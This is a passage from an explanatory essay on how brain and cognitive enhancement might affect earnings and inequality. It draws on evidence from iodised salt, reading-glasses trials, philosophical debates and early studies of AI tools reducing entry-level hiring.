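Less than 0.3% of Americans who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If millions of people were eligible, firms might offer less and let the government make up part of the difference, much as farmers did under the old English poor relief. Hyman, Kovak and Leive acknowledge this risk in *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

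The problem with training is that a small programme's results may not hold when it expands. If a city has 500 vacancies for computer technicians, a course that trains 200 people can place nearly all of them, but one that trains 5,000 can't unless employers create more jobs. Some trainees would find no job, and others would take jobs that people outside the programme would have got. The trials can't detect this because they compare participants with a small number of rejected applicants.

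The Danish experiment shows that job-search support can help participants partly at the expense of other unemployed people. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier and colleagues, 2018) reports that unemployed people in the two counties who were not in the programme found jobs more slowly than before, relative to people in the rest of Denmark. According to the study's model, extending the programme to everyone would have made the country worse off, although an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits suggested the opposite.

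Success in one place also does not guarantee success elsewhere. Per Scholas, a New York training provider, raised second-year earnings by 35% for people who entered around 2004 and by 26% for those who entered around 2012. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) still gives it only the second-highest rating, which is mainly for programmes that have succeeded at one site and need a trial at another.

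A national programme would therefore probably achieve less per person than the best trials. The shortfall is likely to be smallest for wage insurance that starts with a limited group, such as displaced workers over 50, and largest for courses that prepare people for a small number of good jobs.

A larger programme would have an advantage over TAA if it covered everyone who lost a job. TAA investigators had to decide whether imports or automation had caused a layoff, which slowed the process and excluded people who needed help. Leibenluft suggests that most support for workers displaced by AI should be available to all displaced workers, with extra help for those who face unusual difficulties. The case for covering everyone is even stronger when enhancement causes the layoffs. A draughtsman whose firm closed because enhanced competitors worked faster might never learn that the competitors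 had implants, and medical privacy could make this impossible to prove.

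## How much more do people earn when their abilities are improved?

Enhanced workers can displace their colleagues only if the enhancement makes them noticeably more productive, and they have a financial reason to want it only if some of the extra output raises their pay. No study has measured the earnings of healthy adults before and after an enhancement. The closest evidence comes from interventions that corrected a deficiency or restored a lost function. Cheap reading glasses raised workers' output by between 6% and about 20%. Iodised salt greatly raised the intelligence of some Americans, but raised employed people's pay by only about 1%.

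### The problem with comparing people's IQs

*Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) cites an estimate that each additional IQ point is associated with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a 10-point gain would raise a man's income by 21% and a woman's by 36%.

People with high IQs tend to earn more, but they also tend to have richer parents, better health and more schooling, all of which can raise pay. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have data on. The effect of ability itself also builds up over a lifetime. A child who finds school easy stays there longer and starts in a better job, and an implant at 40 comes too late to affect either.

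Better evidence comes from cases where some people's abilities improved and others' did not, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Randomised trials are designed to create such cases, and a sudden change in the food supply can come close to doing so.

### Iodised salt

A fetus needs iodine for its brain to develop, and a shortage early in pregnancy permanently lowers the child's intelligence. In the early 20th century, food and water in parts of the northern United States contained little iodine, and many people there had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. The Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt nationwide in 1924. By 1930 the iodised salt outsold plain salt eight to one.

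In *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) used military records to estimate the effect of iodisation on ability. Second World War enlistees born in iodine-poor areas after iodisation were more likely to join the Air Force, which took recruits with high test scores. They estimated a gain of about 15 IQ points for the most deficient quarter of the population. The estimate is indirect because they inferred test scores from where the army sent people.

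*When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018) estimated the effect of iodisation on income using census records of 2.4 million people born between 1920 and 1931. The researchers calculated the difference in income between people born before and after iodisation in states with high rates of goitre, then subtracted the same difference in states with low rates. Feigenbaum and Gross used a similar method to compare cities that had and had not switched to dial telephones.

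Everyone in the sample had access to iodised salt by late childhood, so the comparison isolates the effect of exposure before birth. Earlier cohorts showed no sign that the two groups of states were already diverging, and the results held up after adjustments for malaria, school-leaving laws and the Depression.

The headline result is an 11% rise in income, which is easy to misread. Adhvaryu and colleagues wanted to include people with no income, and zero has no logarithm, so they used a substitute:

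sinh⁻¹(income) = ln(income + √(income² + 1))

On this scale, a person who goes from no income to $10,000 a year moves up by about 9.9. Employment rose by 0.7 percentage points, which would add about 0.07 (0.007 × 9.9), so roughly 7 of the 11 points probably come from people starting work rather than from workers earning more. The percentage would be larger if incomes were measured in cents instead of dollars.

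Among people who worked, income rose by about 1% for both sexes, though the estimate for women is imprecise. Women's labour force participation rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of about 45%. If the women who joined the labour force earned as much as those already in it, average income across all women, including those who didn't work, rose by around 4%.

Women under 40 gained most, and their labor force participation rose by 2.2 percentage points. The effect on participation disappeared by the time women were in their forties and fifties. Adhvaryu and colleagues think many could afford to stop working by then because they had earned more when young and had married men with higher incomes. Nearly all men already had jobs, so greater ability could not bring many more of them into work. Extra schooling explains little of the gains, because it amounted to about two weeks.

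The pay gain is small for such a large change in ability. Suppose the share of people who gained 15 IQ points was 25 percentage points higher in high-goitre states than in low-goitre ones. Average IQ would then have risen by 3.75 points more in the high-goitre states, and the correlation between IQ and income would predict 8% more income for men. If the shares differed by only 10 percentage points, the predicted gain would be 3%. The 1% rise for men in work implies 0.3% to 0.7% more pay per IQ point. The true return could be higher, because a state's goitre rate is a crude measure of how much iodine any one mother had, and such measures tend to make effects look smaller.

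Iodised salt benefited people exposed to it before birth, but it harmed some older people, who had been born too early to get that benefit. Feyrer and colleagues also documented a spike in thyroid-related deaths just after iodised salt appeared, mostly among older people, especially women. A thyroid that has adapted to scarce iodine can produce dangerous amounts of hormone when iodine suddenly becomes plentiful.

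### Reading glasses

From about age 40, the eyes gradually lose the ability to focus on near objects, a condition called presbyopia. Reading glasses correct it, but most people in poor countries who need them don't have them.

Reddy, Congdon and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of providing near glasses on productivity among rural Indian tea workers*, ran a trial with 751 tea pickers aged 40 or over in Assam. They gave free glasses to a randomly chosen half of the pickers and to the rest after 11 weeks. The estates linked pay to the weight of tea picked, and the staff who weighed it did not know who had received glasses.

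| | Before | During the trial | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 25.0 kg a day | 34.8 kg a day | 39.4% |
| No glasses yet | 26.0 kg a day | 30.6 kg a day | 17.7% |

Both groups picked more because peak season had arrived. The published effect, 21.7%, is the difference between the two groups' increases. Without glasses, the first group would probably have picked about 29.5 kg in peak season, and the gain over that amount is closer to 18%. That is still a large return on glasses that cost $10.20 per person, including delivery.

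Glasses helped older pickers most, with an effect of 31.6% at 50 and over compared with 15.8% at 40 to 44. Before the trial the older group picked less than the younger one, but with glasses both groups picked almost exactly the same amount, about 35 kg a day. The glasses therefore removed a disadvantage of age. The pickers knew whether they had received glasses, so extra motivation may explain part of the gain, though probably not why it rose so steeply with age.

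*The effect on income of providing near vision correction to workers* (Sehrin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Bangladesh that randomly assigned 824 people aged 35 to 65, including weavers, tailors, farmers and shopkeepers, to receive glasses immediately or eight months later. Median monthly income started at $35.30 in both groups. Eight months later, it was unchanged in the group still waiting for glasses and 33.4% higher, at $47.10, in the group that had them.

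This figure is less precise than it looks. At the exchange rate used in the trial, $35.30 is 3,000 taka and $47.10 is 4,000 taka, so the gap is one step between round numbers that people reported from memory. The gap was about 12% at the upper quartile, the income that a quarter of each group exceeded. In the main statistical test, people with glasses had 1.38 times the odds of being in a higher quartile of income change, with a margin of error from 1.06 to 1.78. Glasses very probably raised incomes, but the trial can't show precisely by how much, or whether some of the extra trade was taken from neighbours.

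Men and people without paid work at the start were more likely to report large increases in income. People who start with no income are unlikely to report a decrease. The pattern covers both the treatment and control groups, so it doesn't show that glasses helped these people more than others.

The newest trial found a much smaller effect. Ophthalmology Times' *Correcting textile and garment workers' vision translates to billions for low-income countries* (2026) reports that glasses raised the output of 682 Indian garment workers by 5.7% over 12 weeks, with a margin of error from about 1% to 10%. The workers' average age was 41. Most needed only a weak correction, according to *Glasses good for business*, a fact sheet from VisionSpring, which distributes glasses and took part in the research. They also wore the glasses less than the tea pickers did. Use rose from 41% in week 4 to 65% in week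 12, according to IAPB's *Free reading glasses boost productivity among Indian garment workers*.

Age can't account for the whole difference, since even tea pickers in their early forties gained 15.8%. A picker can work as fast as her eyes and hands allow, while a machine operator on a production line may have to wait for the person before her. The garment trial also measured output, not pay, and a worker on a fixed hourly wage earns no more from a 5.7% rise in output unless the employer shares the gain.

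### Cochlear implants and childhood lead

Cochlear implants are a closer match to brain implants because they require surgery, electronics and months of practice. In *Cochlear implantation* (2012), Monteiro and colleagues compared the incomes of patients at a Toronto hospital before and after they received an implant, and found that the median rose by about 40%. Much of this increase may not be due to the implant, because there was no randomly chosen comparison group, pay usually rises over time, and people who are doing well may be more willing to answer a survey about their income. The result makes it plausible that restored hearing helps people earn more, but it doesn't reliably show how much more.

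Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak can often follow speech again with an implant. People born deaf usually need one in early childhood to get the same benefit, because the brain learns to interpret speech most easily in those years.

Lead damages the developing brain, so it has the opposite effect to an enhancement. *Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status at Age 38 Years* (Reuben et al., 2017) followed 565 New Zealanders whose blood lead was measured at age 11. Each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood was associated with an IQ 1.6 points lower at 38 and a job of slightly lower status. This is also a correlation, but it is more convincing than most because the lead came largely from petrol and reached rich and poor children alike. The study recorded occupations instead of earnings, so it supports the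 idea that a childhood loss of ability lasts into working life but doesn't show how much income is lost.

### Why gains above normal may pay less

All these interventions restored a function or prevented damage. Raising a normal ability may pay less, for several reasons.

Most jobs suit people with ordinary abilities, so improving one ability beyond that level may add little. Once a tea picker can tell a bud from a leaf, sharper sight hardly helps, because the picker's output then depends on hand speed. A surveyor who could calculate twice as fast would not complete twice as many surveys, since driving to each site would still take as long.

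Correcting a deficiency can also bring people into work, as iodine seems to have done for some young women. Like the men in the salt study, most healthy adults who might buy an enhancement already have jobs, so they could earn more only through higher pay or longer hours.

Biology may also limit these gains. Extra iodine helps a fetus that lacks it, but there is no reason to expect more and more iodine to keep raising children's intelligence. In the stimulant trials, people who did well on the placebo tended to do worse on methylphenidate, which suggests a similar limit.

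There are exceptions in occupations where a small lead wins the contract or the patent. In those, a modest gain for someone near the top could be worth more than a large gain for someone in the middle. A brain implant might also give people an ability nobody has now, and the distinction between restoring and raising ability would then be little help in estimating its value.

### A range for future enhancements

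The table multiplies different returns per IQ point by two possible gains in ability.

| Basis for the return | Return per IQ point | 5-point gain | 15-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodised salt, if shares differed by 25 points | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| Iodised salt, if shares differed by 10 points | 0.7% | 3% | 10% |
| Correlation for men | 2.1% | 11% | 32% |
| Correlation for women | 3.6% | 18% | 54% |

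Methylphenidate, a stimulant, improves performance on laboratory tests by the equivalent of about 3 IQ points, so a 5-point gain would be more than stimulants achieve. A defensible estimate is that a healthy adult who gained 5 points would earn between 0 and 10% more, most likely in the low single digits. The top of that range is close to the correlation between ability and earnings for men, which probably overstates the effect of ability. A device that removed the main obstacle in a particular job could raise earnings more, as glasses did for tea pickers, but only where such an obstacle exists and pay depends on output.

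The evidence for this range is very weak. The lower returns come from a single historical episode, and they combine ability estimates for one set of people with incomes for another. They also depend on an assumption about how many more people were deficient in some states than in others. The gains in ability came from a nutrient that acted before birth, and the incomes are from 1950 to 1980. Applying the result to an adult with an implant assumes that employers would pay as much for ability acquired at 40 as they did for ability present from birth.

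## Would people without enhancement be worse off?

People without enhancement would probably earn less if they did the same work as enhanced people, but might earn more if enhanced people increased demand for the work unenhanced people do. Philosophers began arguing about which effect would be larger well before any device could cause either. They disagree most about whether making enhancement cheap would be enough to protect people who remain unenhanced.

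### Wide benefits and cheap access

The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu set out an economic case for enhancement in *The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancements* (2011). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who think better cause fewer losses, for example through mistakes and accidents.
2. They also earn more themselves.
3. The rest of society gains too.
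4. Enhancement that is cheap and open to everyone need not widen inequality.

Sandberg and Savulescu call inequality the strongest objection to enhancement, and name the licensing of drugs and medical treatments as one obstacle to its use. Licensing also affects inequality. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* points out that people without a relevant diagnosis have to get the drugs through unauthorised routes, so some will have access and others won't.

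Enhancement might even narrow gaps if it helped the least able most, as some drugs seem to, but the evidence is mixed. In the packing experiment, methylphenidate narrowed the gap partly by making the best performers do worse, which benefits nobody.

*Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes a related fairness argument that society should bring as many people as possible up to the IQ needed for a decent life, perhaps the 120 needed to finish university. But what people need depends partly on competition. If twice as many people could finish a degree, employers might well start asking for more than that.

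### The comparison with literacy

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks that both sides have paid too much attention to the enhanced person. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, set out his reasoning, which comes to this when combined with his interviews:

1. New enhancements are similar enough to old ones, such as education and literacy, for experience with the old ones to be a guide.
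2. The old ones made people more productive, and much of the benefit went to others.
3. They often became more valuable to each user as more people had them.
4. Some of them spread quickly after a period in which only elites had them.
5. Enhancements that raise productivity are therefore likely to benefit most people, and governments have a reason to spread them, as they do schooling.

Literacy shows how a benefit can grow with the number of users. In an interview excerpted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), Buchanan says that the only literate person in the world would have some advantages but live in a much poorer world than ours. Widespread literacy also makes life harder for people who can't read. Their illiteracy would matter little in a village where nobody reads, but in a city, employers, banks and hospitals assume that everyone can.

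Buchanan does not expect every enhancement to spread. Andersen (2012), in *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement*, asked him whether new enhancements would spread as literacy and mobile phones had. He answered that advanced brain-computer interfaces would presumably be very expensive and could bring "very serious problems of inequality". The comparison with literacy therefore fits a cheap pill or headset much better than a brain implant. Literacy also needed public schools to spread, not just low prices, and those schools, like the American high schools, did little for adults already at work.

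### Why cheap enhancement might not be enough

Michele Loi, also a philosopher, replied to Buchanan, Sandberg and Savulescu in The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment*, an essay from 2015. Loi grants that enhancement could become cheap and argues that the gap would widen anyway:

1. Computers became affordable for nearly everyone, and enhancers might do the same.
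2. Computers still let one highly skilled person do work that used to take several, and enhancers would too.
3. The people displaced find new jobs only if higher productivity makes the economy grow.
4. Growth could stall, because people who have lost well-paid jobs buy less.
5. Many of the remaining jobs, such as cleaning and food preparation, gain little from sharper thinking.

On this argument, access to enhancement would not by itself protect people, because some of those who have it would still lose out. For example, a former bookkeeper with an enhanced memory who now cleans offices would earn a cleaner's wage.

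In *Technological unemployment and human disenhancement* (2015), Loi argues that current computing technology worsens more people's abilities and prospects than it improves. A reconstruction of the argument published by IEET, a technology think tank, objects that Loi shows that the affected workers have worse prospects, but not that they have weaker abilities. It adds that less work could be good for people if society shared the gains widely.

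The claim that growth would stall is the weakest part of Loi's essay. Enhanced workers and their employers would have more money, and spending or investing it would create demand, so a slump would last only if they held on to it. Loi also assumes that enhancement would barely change the number of experts. If it helped bookkeepers qualify as accountants, there would be more accountants and their pay advantage would shrink, as the advantage of educated American workers did while high schools expanded. Finally, he wrote before AI made it much less safe to assume that computers cannot replace creative specialists.

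His central point still holds despite these objections. When one expert does the work of several, whether the others are worse off depends on what they do and how much more customers buy.

### What decides the effect on other people's pay

Suppose an industry's only cost is labour, and it employs an enhanced group and an unenhanced one. If the size of each group stays the same and employers pay people the value of what they add, a standard economic model gives, for small changes,

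change in non-users' pay ≈ s × g × (1/σ − 1/η)

Here g is the percentage rise in how much each enhanced worker can do, and s is the enhanced group's share of the industry's wages. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one group's work can replace the other's. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Workers without enhancement gain if η is larger than σ.

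The table assumes that enhancement raises the enhanced group's output by 10% and that this group earns half of the industry's wages.

| Work of the two groups | Sales respond weakly to price (η = 0.4) | Sales respond strongly (η = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary (σ = 0.5) | −2.5% | +7.5% |
| Nearly interchangeable (σ = 5) | −11.5% | −1.5% |

People whose work complements that of enhanced workers don't always gain. If enhanced architects finish plans faster but clients order hardly any more buildings, the price of a building project falls, and draughtsmen's pay can fall too. People who do nearly the same work as enhanced colleagues lose in both columns, but they lose little when cheaper products sell in much larger quantities. These losses are in money, and lower prices would usually make up for only a small part of them, since few people spend much of their income on their own industry's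 product. The calculation also ignores people who leave for another industry, which would reduce the losses.

German data suggest that having more of one kind of work can lower some colleagues' pay and raise others'. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) studied pay at firms after 34,000 unexpected deaths of employees. A death is roughly the reverse of an enhancement, because the firm suddenly has less of one kind of work. Pay rose for colleagues in the same occupation, which suggests that they were substitutes for the worker who died. When a high-skilled or specialised worker died, pay fell for people in other occupations, so they had probably benefited from working with that person.

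If these results also hold in reverse, an enhanced engineer would lower the pay of the other engineers at the firm and raise the pay of its technicians. The loss to the engineers is better established than the gain to the technicians. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) report only the effect within the same occupation in the abstract of a later version. The results may not hold in reverse, because a sudden shortage is more urgent than extra capacity and firms may react to it differently.

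The deaths are also evidence about bargaining power. A death affects the survivors' pay, which would not happen if firms could replace anyone immediately at the going wage. Jäger and colleagues conclude that replacing existing workers is expensive. That expense gives employees some room to ask for more than the least they would accept. Enhancement could reduce that room for non-users, because a firm loses less from a resignation if its enhanced staff can cover for anyone who leaves. A union could counter this by negotiating a share of the gains for everyone, a protection the hand-loom weavers lacked.

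Losses may also be temporary. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* presents a model in which the wages of workers whom AI can replace start rising again once AI has spread, while the wages of workers whose skills complement AI rise throughout. If enhancement followed the same course, older non-users might retire before their pay recovered.

On this evidence, Loi is probably right about people who compete directly with enhanced workers, and Buchanan is probably right about many people who work alongside them or buy what they produce. Both effects would be small for most people if the first generation of enhancers brings only modest gains in ability, as seems likely.

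### Positional advantage and the pressure to adopt

A positional advantage disappears once everyone has the device, but other people may still benefit. If a hospital hires the ten surgeons with the highest test scores, it will still hire only ten when every applicant is enhanced, but its patients may get better surgeons.

Few benefits are purely positional. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* describes education and wealth as "position-sensitive", meaning that rank matters because it leads to other things, such as jobs, whose supply is not fixed. A government can therefore help people with low rank without making everyone equal, either by increasing the number of good jobs or by making pay and respect depend less on rank. For example, if better surgeons allow the hospital to open another operating theatre, it will have more than ten posts to fill.

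Positional advantage can push people to adopt a device they would rather nobody had. An applicant who expects the others to use it will fall behind by refusing, and each new user increases the disadvantage of refusing for the next person. *Can Neuromodulation also Enhance Social Inequality?* predicts that for some time this would affect only small, very competitive fields. It proposes that governments fund research on enhancers that help everyone equally, and suggests adjusting rankings afterwards to offset the advantage of people who respond unusually well. Adjusted rankings might work in an entrance exam but would be hard to defend in surgery, because a patient wants the best surgeon regardless of how the surgeon became the best.

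For now, people without enhancement have little reason to feel pressured to get it. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, note that the best implants have about 1,000 electrodes, each detecting a few of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons. They think implants for healthy people may at first do little more than control phone apps.

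### Could early users decide who comes next?

In *Yes, we can! But should we?* (November 2026), Fekete coins the word "neuroscaping" for deliberately changing the brain's activity to achieve a chosen result, such as enhancement or a change in mood or experience. Fekete worries that the first users would be people who are already rich. Their new abilities would earn them more money, which would buy better neuroscaping. The worry goes beyond wages, since these users could eventually have more influence than others over who gets access next.

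Fekete does not think this outcome is inevitable and supports developing the technology. Fekete discloses being chief science officer at brain.space, a company that measures brain activity. The paper is a philosophical argument and offers no data on how strong the feedback would be.

The strength of the feedback matters a lot. Suppose one family starts with $10,000 a year more than another, and each extra dollar of income buys enough enhancement to bring in a further m dollars a year. If m is below 1, the gap eventually settles at

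final gap = $10,000 / (1 − m)

With m at 0.2, the gap stops growing at $12,500. It grows without limit only if m is 1 or more. Nobody has measured m for an enhancement. If a healthy adult who gained 5 IQ points earned only a few per cent more, m would probably be well below 1 at first, though a much more powerful device could change that.

Enhanced people could gain political influence even if their incomes didn't rise. Jefferson and colleagues consider an enhanced elite that becomes skilled at using politics to serve its own interests. They reply that policy could ensure a balanced distribution of enhancements, and that better-informed people may also be more tolerant and cooperative. They add that a group campaigning for its own interests often helps others, for example by demanding better economic management. They also cite evidence that voters may dislike candidates whose IQ is more than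 about 20 points above their own, which would limit an elite's success in elections but not in lobbying.

The point about shared interests is convincing for economic policy but much less so for access, because early users may have a direct interest in keeping others out. Large farmers in the English parishes had a similar opportunity and ran poor relief in a way that kept their own wage bills down. But early users of an implant also need its maker to survive, and the people whom Second Sight abandoned would have been safer if the company had had thousands more customers. I expect early users to want the implant to sell widely, but not to people who compete with them, so the danger of exclusion is probably greatest where a profession controls its own entry requirements.

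### When refusal costs a job

Cheap devices don't help people who don't want them or whose doctors advise against them. Fekete observes that people can be legally free to refuse enhancement and still end up disadvantaged for refusing, at school and in politics as well as at work.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that addresses this pressure. According to a UNESCO brochure, workplace use should be strictly voluntary, employers should consult workers and decide jointly with them, and workers who opt in should be able to opt out at any time. Under the Recommendation, there should also be no implicit coercion, and governments should ensure that their rules on enhancement do not worsen social inequality. The Recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025), so workers can rely on it only where national law adopts it.

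Even as binding law, these rules would do more to restrain an employer who hands out headsets than to limit competition between job applicants. A firm could leave the choice entirely to its staff and still promote whoever produced most. It could also set a high output target and so hire people who had bought their own implants, without asking anyone about implants. A ban on asking applicants about implants would protect their privacy but wouldn't change the target. People could refuse enhancement more safely if employers had to justify output targets by the needs of the job, as they sometimes have to justify physical tests.

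### Disabled people

*Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009) imagines a society in which most people have enhancements that let them work together in new and very productive ways. The rest can hardly take part and become in effect "the newly disabled". American law requires reasonable accommodation for disabled people, such as ramps into courthouses. The paper argues that if exclusion from a courthouse is a matter of rights rather than charity, so is exclusion from the main forms of work.

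The comparison with disability is a good reason to take the exclusion of unenhanced people seriously, but accommodation may not work as well for them. A ramp doesn't slow down people who use the stairs, whereas including an unenhanced person in a team that shares information through implants could slow the whole team. Employers would resist that far more strongly than they resist ramps.

Disabled people today could gain or lose. They are the first to receive brain implants, and UNESCO expects BCIs to help some people with motor or speech impairments return to work. *Mind, machine, and the law* describes how tools first built for patients have spread to consumer products and enhancement. If healthy people get faster BCIs, the typing speed that an implant restores to a disabled person might no longer be enough for an office job. An employer might also refuse to adapt a workplace on the grounds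 that the employee could get an implant instead. People whose condition rules out surgery would then be worse off than before anyone had implants.

### Gaps between countries

Workers in poor countries may gain little even from a device they can afford. *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) models how AI tools change the return to skills. In formal firms, which invest in digital tools, people whose abilities complement the tools earn more. In informal businesses, which hardly invest in them, the extra return to those abilities is zero or negative. If enhancement worked in the same way, a street trader with a better memory would have no employer able to use it. The reading-glasses trial in Bangladesh suggests this is too pessimistic for simple aids, because weavers and shopkeepers there seem to have earned more without changing employers.

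Buchanan, Cole and Keohane also give examples of innovations that narrowed gaps: cheap calculators helped people who were bad at arithmetic, and mobile phones let poor people coordinate business cheaply. They propose a new international institution to help important innovations spread, because the benefits of the market don't reach everyone without help.

Trade would spread the wage effects across borders. An unenhanced programmer in Nairobi who sells work online would compete with enhanced programmers in California, even if no one in Kenya had an implant. But a Kenyan patient could benefit from a drug that an enhanced chemist discovered in California. Kenya's government could subsidise devices or training for its own programmers, but it could not tax the Californians to pay for the subsidies.

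### Evidence that would separate the views

An ordinary trial would not show whether enhancement leaves people without it worse off. If enhanced employees ended up earning 5% more than unenhanced colleagues, the enhanced employees might have gained 5%, or the others might have lost nearly 5%. Researchers would need to vary the share of people with the device from town to town, then compare non-users in towns where many people had it with non-users in towns where nobody did. The Danish job-search experiment used a similar comparison and found harm to non-participants.

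| Observation | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Errors and accidents fall, and the least able users gain most | Sandberg and Savulescu |
| People who never adopt can buy more than before, and most people can soon afford the device | Buchanan |
| The pay gap between experts and others keeps widening after nearly everyone has the device | Loi |
| Users' advantage vanishes as others adopt, and total output doesn't rise | The benefit is mostly positional |

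Several of these could be true at once in different occupations, so researchers would have to record people's occupations as well as whether they have the device. The most informative result would be the pay of non-users who work in the same occupation as users, in a place where the device is already cheap. If their pay didn't fall, that would be strong evidence against Loi's argument. Nobody can run that test on implants yet, but researchers could run a rough version as AI tools spread, since these already increase what some workers can do.

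## What does the spread of AI tools show about winners and losers?

AI assistants are the closest thing so far to a mass trial of cognitive enhancement. They help people write, program and analyse faster without changing the brain, and a large share of office workers began using them within three years. Average pay has hardly moved. The clearest losers are young people looking for a first job in occupations where AI can do much of the work. AI may also compete with brain implants.

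### Who uses AI at work

Workers have taken up AI chatbots faster than any earlier technology, according to research cited in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that 46% of American adults in one survey used such tools at work by mid-2025. In Denmark, the share of firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, according to *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026). Earlier technologies took over 40 years on average just to arrive in a country.

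Even so, AI use is uneven. Young Danes use it more than older ones, according to a July poll reported by Meibom (2026) in *AI er rykket ind i stuen*. In the United States, workers with more education use AI more, even within the same occupation. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use that gap to estimate the cost of putting AI to productive use, in time, training and reorganisation. They put the cost at 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. They use education as a proxy for learning ability, so the estimates may partly reflect income or the kind of employer.

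Employers make a large difference to whether workers use AI tools. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2024. Where the employer did nothing, about 40% had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, the figures were 93% and 28%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that such support also narrowed the gaps between demographic groups.

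Take-up of AI tools is similar in Denmark and the United States. In poorer countries, people who work for informal businesses may use a free chatbot, but they are unlikely to get the support that seems to make it useful.

### Novices and experts

Experiments usually find that AI helps weaker workers most. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) describes two of the best known, both from 2023. In the first, professionals with access to a chatbot finished writing tasks 37% faster, and independent evaluators rated their work higher. In the second, AI helped management consultants with routine tasks, but on problems beyond what it could handle, those who relied on it did worse than those without it. AI can now handle far more, but people still risk trusting a wrong answer when a problem is beyond its ability.

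These experiments tested people who already had jobs. A novice who becomes as productive as a colleague with five years' experience benefits, but the firm may then need fewer novices. The experiments did not include the applicants who would lose out.

### Fewer first jobs

The best evidence on those applicants is an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used records from the American payroll company ADP. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how far AI could speed up or take over the work, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 1.10 times as many young workers as in 2022,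 and they had 0.89 times as many:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, just as bootmaking shrank because fewer people entered the trade. Base pay did not adjust, though the records leave out bonuses. Employment of young people fell in jobs where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, but not in jobs where they mainly use it to help them do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than knowledge gained through practice.

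Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the lost openings. Overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, although employment grew in every older group. The figures don't show whether someone who would have become a programmer now earns as much doing something else.

Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Other researchers have pointed out that exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer clearly different from zero. But AI is good at the work graduates do, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect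 along with the effects of other causes. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

The most serious challenge comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. If AI were the cause, one would expect adopters to cut back more. But a firm counted as a non-adopter may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year.

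Newer Danish data suggest the opposite. Bonin and colleagues compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that did not, measuring how far employment at each firm departed from its earlier trend. Relative to trend, employment at adopters was about 6% lower than at non-adopters after two years and 11% lower by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time employees, which hired less. It was widest for young graduates. In exposed occupations, employment at adopters was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

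Bonin and colleagues' later data explain some of the disagreement, since Humlum and Vestergaard's end in December 2024, but not all of it, because Bonin and colleagues already saw a gap by then. Humlum and Vestergaard also measure adoption by whether a workplace encourages chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues measure it by whether a firm uses any AI. Neither study can rule out that firms planning to stay small are more likely to adopt AI. On balance, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but 19% is better read as the size of the gap than as the size of AI's effect.

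Surveys of workers can easily miss this kind of loss, because a graduate who was never hired has no lost job to report. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) discusses a poll of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned last summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% reported a promotion they linked to it.

### Do users earn more?

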